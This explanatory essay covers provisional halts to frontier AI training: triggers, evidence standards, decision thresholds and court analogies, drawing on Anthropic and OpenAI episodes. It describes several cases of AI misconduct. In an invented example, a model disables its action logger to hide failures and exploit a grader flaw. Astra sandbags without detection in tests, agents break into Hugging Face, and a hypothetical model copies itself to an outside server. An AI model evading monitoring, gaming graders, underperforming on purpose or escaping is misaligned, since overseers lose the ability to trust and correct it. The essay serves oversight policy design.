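# Provisional halts to AI training: pausing on early evidence while a full assessment is made

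## What a provisional halt is

A provisional halt stops some or all of the training of an advanced AI model for a short, fixed time because early evidence suggests the model may be dangerous. During the halt, assessors examine that evidence more fully, and by a set date they either confirm the halt or lift it. Similarly, courts freeze disputed money before a trial, and port health officers hold a ship until laboratory results arrive.

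A provisional halt is attractive because it can be imposed quickly, whereas firm evidence about a model's dangers takes time to gather and the model keeps changing as it trains. But early evidence is often wrong, so a rule based on it will sometimes stop a harmless run. The main question is whether a short, reversible pause lowers the stakes enough to justify acting on weaker evidence. This would be harder for states to answer than it is for companies, because a government that accepts such a rule in an international agreement has to trust that its rivals will stop too and that the halt will end when it should. Experience with AI pauses so far comes mostly from companies, and proposals for law come mostly from within single countries, but both are evidence about how a treaty rule might work.

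### Training runs and checkpoints

A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers called weights, and training adjusts those numbers. A frontier training run produces or improves one of the most capable models of its time, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

The run begins with pretraining. A program shows the model some text, the model predicts the next fragment, and the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Over trillions of fragments, the model acquires broad knowledge and a command of language and code. Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a maths problem or repairing a piece of software, and a grader (usually another program) scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks require long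 chains of actions with tools such as a command line or a web browser.

Pretraining is relatively easy for regulators to monitor. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that scaling it up takes so much computing power and energy that they can track who is doing it, and that they can roughly predict a model's abilities from the inputs. But reinforcement learning has become more important. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the research group's index of model capability rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, a change that roughly coincides with developers' increasing focus on reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the speedup, but a rule that covered only pretraining would probably miss part of what makes new models capable.

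A developer can stop a training run and resume it later from a saved checkpoint. A checkpoint contains a copy of the weights at one moment and the other information the training program needs to continue, which includes its place in the data, its current settings, and its record of recent adjustments. Chips fail regularly in large clusters, so engineers routinely save checkpoints at intervals and restart from the latest one. A deliberate halt uses the same process. The developer saves a checkpoint, shuts down the jobs, and later loads the checkpoint and continues, having lost some calendar time and whatever the idle chips could have earned.

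A checkpoint saves only the model, so if an AI agent has already reached an outside computer during training, restoring an earlier checkpoint won't undo anything it did there. The checkpoint is also a working model, which staff can run and thieves can steal while training is paused. But checkpoints make assessors' work much easier, because they can test a model that has stopped changing and compare it with earlier copies.

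A halt to training leaves existing AI products available. As 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains, companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and the public could keep using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as before.

### Two decisions and five settings

A provisional halt involves two decisions. The first, called the preliminary finding, is a quick judgment that the evidence is strong enough to start a halt, though not to confirm it. The second is slower and follows a full assessment. If the assessors find that the danger condition named in the agreement was met, the stop continues as a confirmed halt. If not, training resumes. The time between the two decisions is called the assessment window.

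Anyone drafting such a rule has to choose five settings. The first is the trigger, a condition written down in advance that starts the halt, such as a test result or a security incident. Applying the trigger requires information about the training run. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists what a developer could report, including the capability it expects from the model, how it will monitor risks during training, and where the computing clusters are. An authority that didn't know the expected capability could hardly tell whether a result was surprising, and it would need the cluster locations to know which machines have to stop.

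The scope of an order determines which activities stop. It may cover the whole training run or only part of it, such as training that gives the model access to outside tools. The review deadline is the date by which the assessors' findings must lead to a decision, and the default outcome is what happens if that date passes without one. The exit terms set out who can lift the measure, what a developer must do to have a confirmed halt lifted, and whether a sunset rule ends the measure on a set date unless someone renews it.

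### One flagged run

In an invented example, a developer is ten weeks into the reinforcement-learning stage of a new model, in a country that has joined an agreement with these rules. An inspector reading the logs finds that the model switched off the program that records its actions in 4 of 300 practice tasks. The agreement lists interference with monitoring as a trigger, so she alerts the agreement's technical panel.

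On day 3 the panel makes a preliminary finding. It does not know, and does not yet need to know, whether the model was avoiding observation or merely freeing up memory clumsily. It orders the developer to stop all training in which the model uses tools. The developer saves a checkpoint and shuts those jobs down, and a 30-day clock starts.

The assessors load the frozen checkpoint and run the tasks again with varied instructions. They also test the checkpoints from weeks four and eight. The week-four model never touches the recorder, and the week-eight model occasionally does. The frozen checkpoint does so most often when the log would show a failed attempt, which is strong evidence against the innocent explanation. On day 24 the panel confirms the halt.

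Release takes longer. The developer finds a flaw in its grader, which had been giving full marks to attempts with missing logs. It repairs the grader and resumes training from the week-four checkpoint in short supervised steps, and the assessors repeat their tests at each step. On day 70 the assessors are satisfied, and the panel lifts the remaining restrictions. The developer has lost six weeks of discarded training and the time it spent waiting.

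If the behaviour had disappeared once engineers gave the model more memory, the halt would have been a false alarm. The panel would have lifted it, perhaps in the second week, and the run would have continued from the saved checkpoint. If the assessors had still been arguing on day 33, the default outcome would have taken effect.

### Bans, company delays and waiting periods

Three other measures also slow or stop AI development, and public debate often runs them together with a halt of this kind.

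| Measure | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional halt | Preliminary evidence about a particular run | A decision after assessment, or the default outcome |
| Standing ban | A law or treaty coming into force | Repeal or amendment |
| Voluntary company delay | The company's own choice | The company's own choice |
| Waiting period | Completion of any new model that the rule covers | The calendar |

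A standing ban does not depend on a finding about any particular model. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026), the bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. The pause is temporary, but it is not a provisional halt, because new legislation would end it regardless of what anyone had learned about a given model.

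Company delays can come closer to a provisional halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the matching safeguards are ready. Such a condition is a kind of trigger, and OpenAI's pause in September 2026 followed an incident. But the company decides whether its trigger has been met and when to resume, and it can rewrite the policy. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

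A waiting period is a fixed delay for every new model. It applies regardless of the evidence, so nobody has to argue over whether the evidence is good enough, and a false alarm can't trigger it. But it delays harmless and dangerous models equally, and lets both proceed when it ends, even if the tests look bad.

### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

A recent announcement shows how easily these measures can be confused. On 30 November 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an outline for AI legislation and several steps the company was taking on its own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down. Headlines the next day reported a delay in training over safety concerns, which sounds like a provisional halt.

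Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Amodei as saying that the reason was not a safety or security incident, or credible concern about one. Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), and he said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The delay therefore had no trigger and no training run to examine, since pretraining had not begun, and the January decision rests with the company itself.

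Amodei defended the six-week delay as a real sacrifice, noting that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that the delay achieves much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he reports that in the group's model it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

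Verification is the weaker point. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It grants that there probably was a delay, since Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. An international agreement could not rely on that kind of assurance.

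Anthropic's second step was a rule that, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He is targeting recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models.

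Both are waiting periods that apply to every sufficiently advanced model, suspicious or not, and restrict one use of a finished model while training continues elsewhere in the company. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that researchers keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day version would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures agree fairly well, but they all come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

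The agency's discretion is harder to classify. If the agency lengthened the wait for everyone, the measure would still be a waiting period. If it could lengthen the wait for one model because that model had done badly in tests, and had to decide by a fixed date whether to keep the extension, it would be imposing a provisional halt on one use of the model. Amodei's wording does not make clear which he means.

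Another part of Amodei's outline is closer to a provisional halt. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei wants government to be able to block internal training, as well as commercial releases, where they present "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a well-defined administrative process. This power covers training and depends on a judgment about risk, but it involves only one decision. The government finds the risk unacceptable and blocks the run, which amounts to a confirmed halt with no provisional halt before it. To make it a provisional halt, legislators would have to add a lower standard for a short first order, keep "unacceptable risk" as the standard for continuing it, and specify the deadline, the default and the exit.

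Such a power would partly answer a complaint from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who observes that the major developers already test their models before release and asks what consequences mandatory tests would carry. With this power, a bad result could start a halt. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project have a more basic objection to case-by-case regulation. According to Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine a model's future dangers reliably, so approval may only lend respectability to companies that continue dangerously. If they are right about the science, a month of assessment will often leave assessors no more certain than when they started. The objection is strongest against forecasts of what a model might become able to do. It is weaker when the halt is triggered by something the model has already done, like the tampering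 in the imagined case, because assessors can try to reproduce it.

### The state of the law

American states have begun to legislate for frontier developers, starting with disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from earlier in 2026, Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. An incident report could supply the evidence for a trigger, but a disclosure requirement doesn't give a state the power to stop a training run. In the same essay, Amodei proposed letting the government block a model's deployment after outside testing. His November outline extended that proposed power to training.

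Anthropic's lobbyists had meanwhile promoted a draft federal bill with a much narrower power. According to Tech Trenches, the draft let only the Commerce Department seek a federal court order against a model, and only if a catastrophe was imminent. It defined a catastrophe as losses above $1 billion or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A judge's order can be quick and temporary, so the procedure somewhat resembles a provisional halt. But it requires stronger evidence, since an official with an ambiguous early warning would have no case to bring.

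Legislators could therefore assemble a provisional halt to training from powers now under discussion, but none of the American measures described here contains it in full. Statutes elsewhere on product safety or national emergencies may well cover training runs without naming them. Amodei welcomes White House steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. The two governments could use a hotline to pass on the alert in a case like the imagined one, but they would need a further agreement before either had to stop a run in response.

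## Preliminary findings and confirmed findings

A preliminary finding needs only good reason to suspect danger, whereas a confirmed finding needs proof that the model meets the agreed danger condition.

Drafters can word the lower standard in two ways, and one is much easier to meet. "The panel cannot exclude danger" is true of almost any model that nobody has tested, so a panel using those words could halt a run just because it knew little about the model. "The panel reasonably suspects danger" requires something specific, such as a test result or a logged incident. A sensible rule would require both specific evidence of the danger and that no test so far has ruled it out.

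The confirmed finding needs a different standard from the preliminary one because more testing rarely rules out danger. Testers can show only what they managed to get a model to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model the company released in September, treats its test results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since better prompting or further training might bring out abilities the testers missed. If a panel asked again after 30 days whether it could rule out danger, the answer would usually be no, and the halt would continue on the evidence that started it.

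Astra passed OpenAI's warning line on three of four tests of whether it could help a novice make a known biological weapon, though OpenAI suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI treats the model as having this ability as a precaution, but says laboratory studies may change the conclusion. That is reasonable for a company deciding which safeguards to install. A halt based on the same reasoning could last indefinitely, because there is no deadline for finishing the studies.

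A confirmed finding therefore has to rest on something assessors can demonstrate. For hacking ability, an agreement might require them to show that the model can break into a stated number of systems from an agreed list, without human help, in a test that another team can repeat. If they can't show this, they haven't confirmed the finding, even if they are still worried.

### OpenAI's two findings on Astra

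The nearest real case is OpenAI's handling of Astra in the weeks before its release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many hardened, or specially protected, critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

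OpenAI judges its own models. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes recommendations, senior management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards.

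On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It published no scores. OpenAI had specific evidence for its concern, namely Astra's strong results, though its wording suggests only that it had failed to exclude danger. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and let other work continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

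The confirmed finding came 25 days later, on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first Critical model. The evidence shows how much a second round of testing can add. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that some of the answers were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

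Company experts also set Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours it broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours. If the experts had stopped at the first browser attack, their finding would have rested on an easier target than the Critical condition specifies.

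The outside evidence is less clear. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The condition refers to *many* hardened systems, and OpenAI's own expert tests describe only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's conclusion is still defensible, because Astra found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases in Irregular's tests, and a company should err on the side of caution. But a developer contesting a confirmed halt would argue that two systems are not many, and the panel would have no agreed number to cite in reply.

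OpenAI used the 25 days for repairs as well as tests. On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it still called the evidence preliminary. Many Astra jobs remained paused while engineers moved them into more isolated computing environments, starting with safety research. The company also strengthened Astra's refusals of hacking requests and tested its other safeguards. (A two-week pause in some reinforcement learning had a separate cause, an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.)

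By 1 September OpenAI considered these safeguards good enough for release. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The confirmed finding did not lead to a confirmed halt, because OpenAI judged the safeguards adequate on the same day that it judged the model dangerous.

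An agreement has to separate judgments about capability from judgments about safeguards. If its danger condition covers capability alone, a powerful model will stay halted however well the developer guards it. If the condition is capability without adequate safeguards, assessors have to examine both, and the agreement must state who has to prove that the safeguards work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, puts that burden on developers. It argues that they should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, though it concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. This seems right for safeguards, which the developer designs and knows best, but it would be a poor rule for capability, because the developer would then have to prove that its model can't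 do something.

### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger starts a halt when a measurement crosses a threshold. With a discretionary trigger, a panel weighs the evidence and decides whether to halt. Both of OpenAI's findings on Astra were discretionary, although the company compares some test scores with what it calls indicative thresholds.

Automatic triggers are faster, and they avoid an early argument on an international panel, where members from rival states might vote along national lines. But the scores they rely on can be very misleading. A trigger set at 90% on ExploitBench would have started a halt on a score that OpenAI thinks may be inflated. A trigger can also miss a real risk because a score is too low. On one test of practical knowledge about making biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% warning line, partly because it refused many of the questions.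 When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate, the score was 90%, so whether a trigger at the warning line started a halt would depend on how refusals were counted.

Developers can also game a number by testing before the last improvements to a model or by making little effort to bring out its abilities. A model might also hide what it can do. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without detection, although the tests were designed to make it evade monitoring. Even when developers test honestly, tests can become less useful as models improve. OpenAI retired two of its older hacking tests because they no longer separated strong models from stronger ones. A treaty that takes years to amend should therefore define the dangerous ability and leave a technical body to update the tests.

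A panel can discount a contaminated score, and it can act on an incident that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. It is slower than a fixed rule, though, and its members may yield to political pressure or treat one country more strictly than another. A developer can also influence a panel by controlling what it sees.

OpenAI has combined the two methods for individual training jobs. It says automated detectors monitor for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft. If they identify a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

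A treaty could use the same arrangement with longer time limits. A measurement crossing a set threshold would start the halt, and the panel would have perhaps three days to cancel it as an obvious error. The panel should also be able to start a halt itself, because no list of thresholds will cover every danger. Confirmation should always require human judgment, since a mistake at that stage can last much longer.

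### Perplexity as an automatic trigger

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that might serve in such a rule. His essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reported that in September he had called for developers to slow down voluntarily until the industry had safety standards.

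Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A program called a tokenizer first cuts an unseen passage into fragments, or tokens. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tester records the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity, *L*, is the average over all *N* tokens:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

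Perplexity is e raised to the power *L*, and lower is better. OpenAI's log-perplexity for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, is about 0.99. Assuming natural logarithms, this is a perplexity of 2.7, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. The model that began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at log-perplexities between 0.70 and 0.68, where perplexity is about 2.

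The measure is attractive as a trigger because OpenAI already tracks it, so an extra check should take little effort. It has also remained useful since GPT-2, while models have repeatedly become too capable for ordinary benchmarks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling it a natural metric for setting limits.

The biggest gap in a perplexity trigger is progress after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering, greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The trigger would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. A developer that wanted to avoid a halt could also stop pretraining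 just short of the threshold and use its remaining computing power for reinforcement learning.

Scores from different developers are also hard to compare. OpenAI measures perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and other developers use other data. Their tokenizers also split the same text into different numbers of tokens, which changes the average error per token. Microsoft could report a directly comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, which gave it access to the test data. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that developers may need to report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total prediction error by the length of the raw text, so the number of tokens no longer matters, but developers would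 still need to use the same text.

Inspectors would have to keep that text secret. A developer trying to avoid this trigger would want its model to predict the text badly, and if it knew the text, it could remove similar material from the training data. Inspectors also could not rely on self-reporting. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from the company's internal code. Inspectors could solve both problems by bringing their own text and running the test at the developer's site.

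Choosing the line is harder. Text is partly unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller reductions in perplexity will correspond to larger increases in intelligence. The window he identifies is 0.02 wide, so a measurement error of 0.01 would cover half of it. Toby Ord, a researcher who studies AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

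Even a perfect measurement of perplexity would reveal little about a particular danger. Pachocki doesn't know which capabilities will appear in the window. A model that crossed the threshold would be more capable than its predecessors in ways nobody had yet examined, so a panel couldn't exclude danger, but it wouldn't have enough evidence for reasonable suspicion. Perplexity would work better as an automatic signal to begin testing, with a halt if the tests produced specific evidence. States could agree to halt on perplexity alone, but they would be stopping models for being new, and the rule would be close to a waiting period.

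OpenAI's leaders took up the proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. InfoCom reports that they left open how to enforce the limits and what part governments would play. OpenAI has separately promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop.

### Hard cases

Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server in one test, but not when assessors repeat the test. If the agreement's danger condition concerns *ability*, one genuine success is enough. The assessors can check that the model's method works, even if the model never uses it again. If the condition concerns how the model *tends* to behave, they need to know how often it does this, and a few uneventful repeats are weak evidence. A model that misbehaves in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent attempts without misbehaving.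 It takes about 300 attempts to bring that chance down to 5%.

The panel should fix the number of repeat tests before testing starts. The assessors should match the original conditions closely, since models may behave differently when they detect a test. If none of the repeats reproduces the original result, the panel should lift the halt, even if nobody can explain that result.

Two weak signals that agree can justify a preliminary finding when neither would alone. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 2% chance that a run is dangerous, and it sees two warning signs, each five times as common in dangerous runs as in harmless ones. One sign raises the chance to about 9%. If the signs are independent, both together raise it to about 34%, which is still too low to confirm the halt. High scores on ExploitBench and on ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, might not be independent, because both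 tests include known flaws in the same JavaScript engine and a model could have memorised answers to both. A high score on fresh flaws together with a security incident would be more persuasive. An automatic trigger would miss this pattern if neither signal crossed its own threshold. A panel can combine the signals, and it should explain in writing why they don't share a cause.

If a developer refuses access, the panel has no results. The refusal is weak evidence about the model, since the developer may be protecting trade secrets or its government may be protecting military work. But if refusing prevented a halt, any developer with something to hide would refuse. OpenAI's way of scoring unanswered biology questions offers a partial solution. If the panel already had a specific reason to ask for a test, it can treat the missing result as a bad one and start a provisional halt.

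The panel can't confirm the halt just because the developer refuses access, since nobody has shown that the model meets the danger condition. The agreement therefore needs obstruction as a separate ground for continuing the halt. The panel would have to show that it made a specific written request, offered a way to protect secrets (such as testing on the developer's own machines), and still received no access by a fixed date. Once the developer let the inspectors in, that ground would lapse and the ordinary assessment would begin. The offer of protection is essential because, without it, a rival state could demand access that no government would grant, then use the refusal to keep the run halted.

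## Does a short pause justify weaker evidence?

The argument for acting on a preliminary finding has two premises. The first is that stopping a safe run by mistake does less harm if the stop lasts four weeks than if it lasts a year. The second is that an authority should need less evidence for an action that would do less harm if mistaken. If both are true, a four-week pause can rest on weaker evidence than a year-long halt.

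The first premise is hard to dispute if the pause ends after four weeks. The second is common sense. Drivers pull over to check a strange engine noise, but they wouldn't scrap the car because of it. However, a longer halt is the only alternative to a pause in the argument. A panel looking at a worrying log file has others, such as letting the run continue while assessors test a saved copy of the model. Whether weak evidence justifies a pause therefore depends on what the panel would otherwise do.

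### Four choices for the panel

Suppose the panel puts the chance that a run is dangerous at *p*. Stopping a safe run costs *c* per week. A full halt lasts *D* weeks and a pause lasts *d* weeks, and a dangerous run that nobody stops does harm *L*. After *d* weeks the assessors finish a test, which correctly identifies a fraction *s* of dangerous runs and a fraction *t* of safe ones. The chance that a dangerous run would do its harm within those *d* weeks if training continued is *h*.

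The values in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Let *c* = 1, so that losses are measured in weeks of stopping a safe run. Let *D* = 52 and *d* = 4. Let *L* = 500, which makes the harm as bad as stopping a safe run for almost ten years. Let the test be right 90% of the time for both kinds of run, and let *h* = 5%.

| Choice | Average cost if the run is safe | Average harm if it is dangerous |
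|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | *L* = 500 |
| Halt for a year | *cD* = 52 | 0 |
| Pause and test | *cd* + (1−*t*)*c*(*D*−*d*) = 8.8 | (1−*s*)*L* = 50 |
| Keep training and test | (1−*t*)*c*(*D*−*d*) = 4.8 | [1−*s*(1−*h*)]*L* = 72.5 |

In the third row, a safe run loses four weeks and has a 10% chance of failing the test and losing the other 48. A dangerous run has a 10% chance of passing the test and then causing harm. In the fourth row, the safe run avoids the four-week stop, but the dangerous run might also cause harm before the result arrives.

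To compare two choices, the panel weights the safe column by 1−*p* and the dangerous column by *p*. Halting outright beats doing nothing when

*p*/(1−*p*) > *cD*/*L*

The left side is the odds that the run is dangerous. The right side is 52/500, so the panel should halt if *p* is above 9.4%. Pausing and testing beats doing nothing when

*p*/(1−*p*) > [*cd* + (1−*t*)*c*(*D*−*d*)]/(*sL*)

This gives 8.8/450, or a *p* of 1.9%. On this comparison the argument for weaker evidence succeeds, because the probability needed to justify the pause is only about a fifth of that needed to justify a year-long halt.

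The comparison with training while testing comes out differently. Both choices use the same test, so the cost of a wrong result is the same and cancels out. Pausing costs an extra *cd* if the run is safe. It helps only if the run is dangerous, would have done its harm during those weeks, and is one that the test would catch. Pausing is therefore better when

*p*/(1−*p*) > *cd*/(*hsL*)

This gives odds of 4/22.5, or a *p* of 15.1%. The panel now needs stronger evidence for a four-week pause than it needed for a year-long halt when the alternative was doing nothing. If *h* is 50% instead of 5%, the threshold falls to 1.7%.

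When *h* is 5%, the panel should leave the run alone if *p* is below about 1.1%, test it without stopping it between 1.1% and 15.1%, and pause it between 15.1% and 46%. Above 46%, it should halt the run without waiting for the test, because a 10% chance of missing a dangerous run is too great a risk. In the earlier example, one warning sign (about 9%) would justify testing, and two (about 34%) would justify a pause. When *h* is 50%, testing without stopping the run is never the best choice, and the panel should pause as soon as *p* passes 1.9%.

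So a panel has to consider how much damage the run could do during the assessment, as well as how likely it is to be dangerous. A model that is only predicting text in pretraining has few ways to do harm within a month, while one practising with tools that reach outside computers has many more. The panel should also count as harm anything that would make a later halt useless, such as the theft of the weights or a copy of the model escaping to an outside server.

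### Assumptions and shorter pauses

These formulas assume that a stop prevents all the harm, that its cost grows at a constant rate, and that stopping a dangerous run costs nothing. They also assume that testing is free and works equally well whether or not training continues. If assessors caught only 80% of dangerous runs while training continued, because the model kept changing, the 15.1% threshold would fall to 5.4%. Testing a saved copy mostly avoids this problem, though a result from a four-week-old copy may not hold for the current model.

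When the alternative is to keep training during the tests, a one-week pause usually needs no less evidence than a four-week pause. If the danger is spread evenly over time, then *h* = *kd* for some constant *k*, and the threshold becomes *cd*/(*kdsL*), or *c*/(*ksL*), which doesn't depend on *d*. A one-week pause costs a quarter as much as a four-week one and prevents a quarter as much harm, so the threshold is still 15.1%.

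A shorter pause would need less evidence if the danger were concentrated in a few days. Suppose the developer plans to give the model internet access for the first time in the coming week, and nearly all of the 5% risk falls in that week. Pausing for that week would prevent almost as much harm as a four-week pause at a quarter of the cost, so the threshold would fall to 4.3%.

Shortening the pause makes it easier to justify over doing nothing only if the test stays accurate. Cutting the pause to one week lowers the threshold from 1.9% to 1.3% if the test is still right 90% of the time. If rushing reduces the test's accuracy to 80% for both kinds of run, the threshold rises to 2.7%.

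### Interim orders in court

Judges face a similar choice when one side in a lawsuit asks for an order before trial. In a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and a distributor it had dropped, Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote that a judge should choose whichever course is likely to make mistakes less costly. He expressed this in a formula for preliminary injunctions, which are orders that last until the trial decides the case. The judge should grant one if

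*P* × *Hp* > (1−*P*) × *Hd*

Under Posner's rule, a judge should grant an injunction if *P* × *Hp* > (1−*P*) × *Hd*, where *P* is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, *Hp* is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and *Hd* is the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning should get the injunction if refusing it would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as granting it. The rule can be rewritten as *P*/(1−*P*) > *Hd*/*Hp*, which has the same form as the threshold for halting outright. Both harms include only what a later award of money cannot repair, and *Hd* includes only the harm the injunction does "while it is in effect". A shorter injunction does less of this harm, so on Posner's reasoning it needs a smaller chance of success.

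Posner said the formula was new but the analysis behind it was standard, citing a 1978 article by the legal scholar John Leubsdorf. Mullenix, in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, traces the formula's roots to Leubsdorf, the judge Learned Hand and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Other judges were wary of it. A concurring opinion in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance* insisted that the traditional standards survived and called the formula a novel "sliding scale".

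Courts have long accepted that graver harm can justify acting on a weaker case. According to the case digest Syfert's *Dist. 50 v. Int'l Union*, a federal appeals court wrote in 1969 that the required chance of success varies with the harm the applicant would suffer without an order. But the U.S. Supreme Court (2008) has since limited how weak the case can be, ruling that a "possibility" of irreparable harm is "too lenient" a standard and that the harm must be likely. That lawsuit concerned the navy's use of sonar, and the Court added that the need for realistic training outweighed even a likely injury. A government whose military wanted a halted model would presumably make the same argument.

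The American court order most like a provisional halt is the temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue before the other side can respond. Under the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 65*, which matches the general federal rule on this point, it lasts at most 14 days unless the court extends it. Judges don't grant these orders on weaker evidence than they need for an injunction lasting until trial, as they should if a short duration justified weaker evidence. In *Meamber v. Javlin One, LLC*, a federal court repeated the usual view that the two standards are "substantially identical", and found that the plaintiff had not met the burden for a restraining order. The Northern District of California's *Cuviello v. City of Belmont* (2023) describes the standards as the same and requires a "clear showing".

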